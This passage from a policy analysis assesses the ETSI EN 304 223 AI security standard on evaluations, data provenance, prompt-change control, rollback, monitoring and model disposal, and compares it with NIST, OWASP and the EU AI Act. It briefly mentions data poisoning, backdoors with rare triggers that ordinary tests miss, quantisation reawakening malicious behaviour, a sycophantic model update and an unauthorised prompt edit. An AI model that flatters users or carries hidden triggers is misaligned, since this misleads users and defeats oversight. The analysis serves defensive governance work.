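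The duty to re-run evaluations is more useful, because an operator can't rely only on the developer's published scores. OpenAI's release tests didn't measure sycophancy, but a customer's own tests might have. However, the standard doesn't specify which evaluations to run or what counts as a pass, and ordinary tests are unlikely to find a backdoor with a rare trigger.

To address poisoned data, the standard requires developers to document where public training data came from and how they used it. ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If researchers later found 250 poisoned documents on a particular site, a developer with these records could check whether it had trained on them.

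### Changes to a live system

ETSI only recommends a log of prompt changes, although bad changes to instructions caused some of the worst faults described earlier. But provision 5.1.2-3 requires developers to keep an audit trail that includes the "lifecycle management of models, datasets and prompts". Such a trail could hardly omit prompt changes, so an auditor could reasonably treat the log as mandatory. ETSI could have avoided this doubt by using "shall" in both provisions.

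A log would have helped xAI investigate the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt, but wouldn't have prevented it. The standard doesn't explicitly require a second person to approve a change. ETSI's guide comes closer by suggesting that staff update a chatbot's system prompt only through an automated release process.

The recommendation to retest after a "major" update doesn't define "major", and developers who underestimate a change are most likely to skip the tests. The shop changed its refund limit by adding one digit, and OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to have a subtle effect.

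The rules on notice also have a gap. Operators must tell end-users before updating a model, but no provision explicitly requires developers to warn operators about a change unless it is a security update. When Google silently redirected requests for a dated version of Gemini, its customers could not have warned their own users in advance. Developers must give operators the information operators need to guide users, which might cover some changes, but an operator should put a specific notice period in its contract.

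The standard also recommends, but does not require, keeping a good state that can be restored. Other provisions partly make up for this by requiring operators to have disaster recovery plans for attacks on AI systems and to test a recovery plan. A test would probably reveal that no working backup existed. ETSI's guide recommends backing up prompts and settings as well as models and data. It warns that restoring an old version may be impossible after an attack, in which case developers have to train a new one.

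The standard requires operators to collect logs but not to analyse them, so an operator could conform even if nobody reads the logs. The guide weakens monitoring further by suggesting that the chatbot app needs no drift detection because it doesn't train on users' prompts. This confuses drift with retraining. As with Michigan's sepsis alerts, a fixed chatbot can perform worse when its inputs change, for example when customers start asking about a new product.

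### Two provisions on the end of life

ETSI treats end of life as a separate phase, whereas the last of RAND's four life-cycle phases is operation. But ETSI's end-of-life phase contains only two provisions, 5.5.1-1 and 5.5.1-2, and neither specifies a deletion method, a deadline or a form of proof.

Under the first requirement, a developer or operator that transfers or shares ownership of training data or a model must involve data custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". For a sale, ETSI presumably means that the seller should delete its remaining copies, since the literal wording would require it to destroy the model it sold. That interpretation doesn't work for shared ownership, where both companies need the model.

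The second applies to decommissioning and requires secure deletion of "applicable data and configuration details", but it doesn't specify which data is applicable or mention weights. Weights are data in the ordinary sense, but the standard often lists models and data separately, including in the provision just before it. An operator could therefore delete its settings, keep the weights on an old server and claim to conform.

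This may be the wrong approach for an investigation, because investigators need the settings as well as the weights. Operators should archive the configuration, or at least the version record, and cite the word "applicable" as justification.

The provisions also leave out much of the work of retiring a model, such as revoking API keys and permissions, removing fallback routes, warning users and finding copies held by partners. A more general duty to limit a system's permissions to what it needs may cover some of this, but an operator that used the end-of-life principle as its checklist would miss it.

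### Whether the companion documents fill the gap

ETSI's guide fills part of it. Its examples of what to delete at decommissioning differ between the four systems:

| System | What to delete | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot app | Conversation logs, prompt data and configurations | Not mentioned |
| Fraud detection | Past transaction data, model weights and configurations | Deleted |
| Language model platform | Customers' uploaded data, after a notice period | Not mentioned |
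| Openly released model | Training and test data, intermediate versions and unreleased models | Only unreleased versions deleted |

Some of the differences make sense. The chatbot's operator uses another company's model through an API, so it has no weights to delete, and nobody can recall weights that the public has already downloaded. The omission of the platform's weights is harder to explain, because the platform would certainly have some.

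For deletion methods, the guide refers readers to NIST's media sanitisation guidance (described in the previous section), but it cites the first revision, which NIST has since replaced. It also recommends that data custodians confirm each deletion, which provides limited proof, but it doesn't set a deadline. Because the guide is only informative, an organisation can ignore these recommendations and still conform to the standard.

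An annex to the guide sets a much stricter aim than either of the two end-of-life provisions. It states that disposal "has to ensure that the AI system cannot be reinstated", in line with privacy law and other regulation. If that applied to every retirement, it would be hard to reconcile with keeping weights for research or investigations, as Anthropic does with Claude Opus 3.

The other companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess whether a system conforms to the standard. It could specify what evidence of deletion an auditor should accept. But in January 2026 techUK described it as still in development, and ETSI doesn't appear to have published it since. For now, organisations have to decide what proof of deletion to keep.

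### How NIST, OWASP and the EU AI Act compare

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which is voluntary US guidance, covers decommissioning more broadly. Govern 1.7 calls for procedures to phase out AI systems safely, without creating new risks. Under Manage 2.4, organisations should assign responsibility for switching off a system that no longer performs as intended. This would be more useful than ETSI's text to a hospital whose sepsis alerts became unmanageable, because the hospital has to decide who can stop the alerts before it considers deleting anything. But these items don't prescribe a deletion method or deadline either.

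OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is more specific. It has 191 requirements, which OWASP intends to be testable, and sorts them into three levels. Level 1 is for every AI system, level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make important decisions, and level 3 for critical ones. The next table compares ETSI's standard with an April 2026 text of OWASP's chapter *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*.

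| Practice | EN 304 223 | OWASP chapter |
|---|---|---|
| File integrity | Developers publish hashes | Authorised people sign model files, and systems reject unsigned or altered ones (level 1) |
| Prompt changes | A log is recommended | Version control and an approved review before release (level 1) |
| Rollback | A restorable good state is recommended | Weights, settings and dependencies all go back together (level 2) |
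| Retirement | Delete "applicable data and configuration details" | A permanent record of who retired the model and when (level 2) |

OWASP's chapter also covers hosted models. At level 1, the operator has to list each hosted model with its provider, its identifier and any fallback routes. At level 2, logs have to contain the exact identifier the provider returned, or a note that it returned none. Such logs would have helped the insurer find the claims that a faulty version had scored, if its provider had returned an identifier. Also at level 2, after a change by the provider, the model has to be evaluated again before the operator continues using it for high-risk work, but this depends on the operator noticing the change. At level 3, if the provider doesn't reveal enough about which model is running, the system has to stop or someone has to approve its continued use.

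Another level 2 requirement is to repeat safety tests on a model after quantising it, because quantisation can trigger malicious behaviour or undo unlearning. The chapter is weaker on disposal. Under a level 3 requirement, an emergency shutdown must also cut off the model's tools and credentials, but the chapter doesn't require anyone to delete a retired model's weights. An operator could usefully combine OWASP's retirement record with ETSI's duty to delete.

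The EU AI Act will be legally binding, but its duties are about keeping records. Providers of high-risk systems will have to keep technical documentation that identifies the system's version, explains how it relates to earlier versions and describes later changes. The systems must also be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

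If a provider deletes all its "configuration details" when it decommissions a high-risk system, it might destroy documentation that the Act requires it to keep. To follow both texts, it should set that documentation aside before it deletes anything.

### Uptake in 2026

There is little evidence so far that organisations use the standard. National bodies have to adopt every European Standard, so the national editions are only a formality. Estonia's has been valid since 31 December 2025, and Slovenia's, also titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), came out on 6 January. According to techUK, the British government was looking for ways to get more companies to use the standard in January 2026. No named company appears to have announced that it conforms, though some may be using the standard privately. Without a published assessment method, a claim to conform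 wouldn't mean very much.

ETSI (2026) has also announced a forthcoming report that applies the principles to generative AI, focusing on problems such as deepfakes and copyright. In June, Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) described a new specification, TS 104 033, for the computing platforms that AI systems run on. The specification covers secure logs and a model bill of materials with verifiable records of a model's development and training history. If cloud platforms provided these, smaller developers could get some of the records that EN 304 223 requires without building their own tools.

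### Whether the standard is too general to audit

One criticism of a baseline like this is that auditors can't apply it consistently. Suppose the shop retires alder-orders-2 and deletes the training conversations and settings, but leaves the weights on a backup drive. One auditor could pass the shop because the standard doesn't mention weights, while another could fail it because the principle is called "Ensure proper data and model disposal". Under OWASP's requirement for a permanent record of each retirement, both auditors would check for the same record.

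But a baseline has to suit many kinds of system. A rule to delete the weights would be meaningless for the chatbot operator, which has none, and would stop a developer from keeping an old model to investigate a later complaint. A detailed rule could also become outdated quickly, as the guide's reference to NIST's old revision shows.

This reply justifies letting organisations choose what they delete, but not the lack of any proof or deadline. Other frameworks pair broad controls with instructions for auditors. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* explains how to assess evidence on model lifecycle management. TS 104 216 could provide similar instructions for EN 304 223.

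When ETSI (2026) launched another specification, TS 104 008, it argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing. That specification sets out a method for automated, continuous assessment. Continuous checks could catch an unlogged prompt change soon after it happened, but a program would need rules with more precise terms than "major update" and "applicable data".

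ETSI could make the end-of-life provisions auditable without prescribing the same treatment for every system by requiring each organisation to write a disposal plan before it puts a model into service. The plan would list what the organisation will delete and keep, the deadline, and the person who must confirm the result. The chatbot operator could write "no weights held", and a developer could choose to keep an encrypted archive. An auditor would compare the plan with the deletion records, and the shop's forgotten backup drive would count as a failure unless the plan had listed it.
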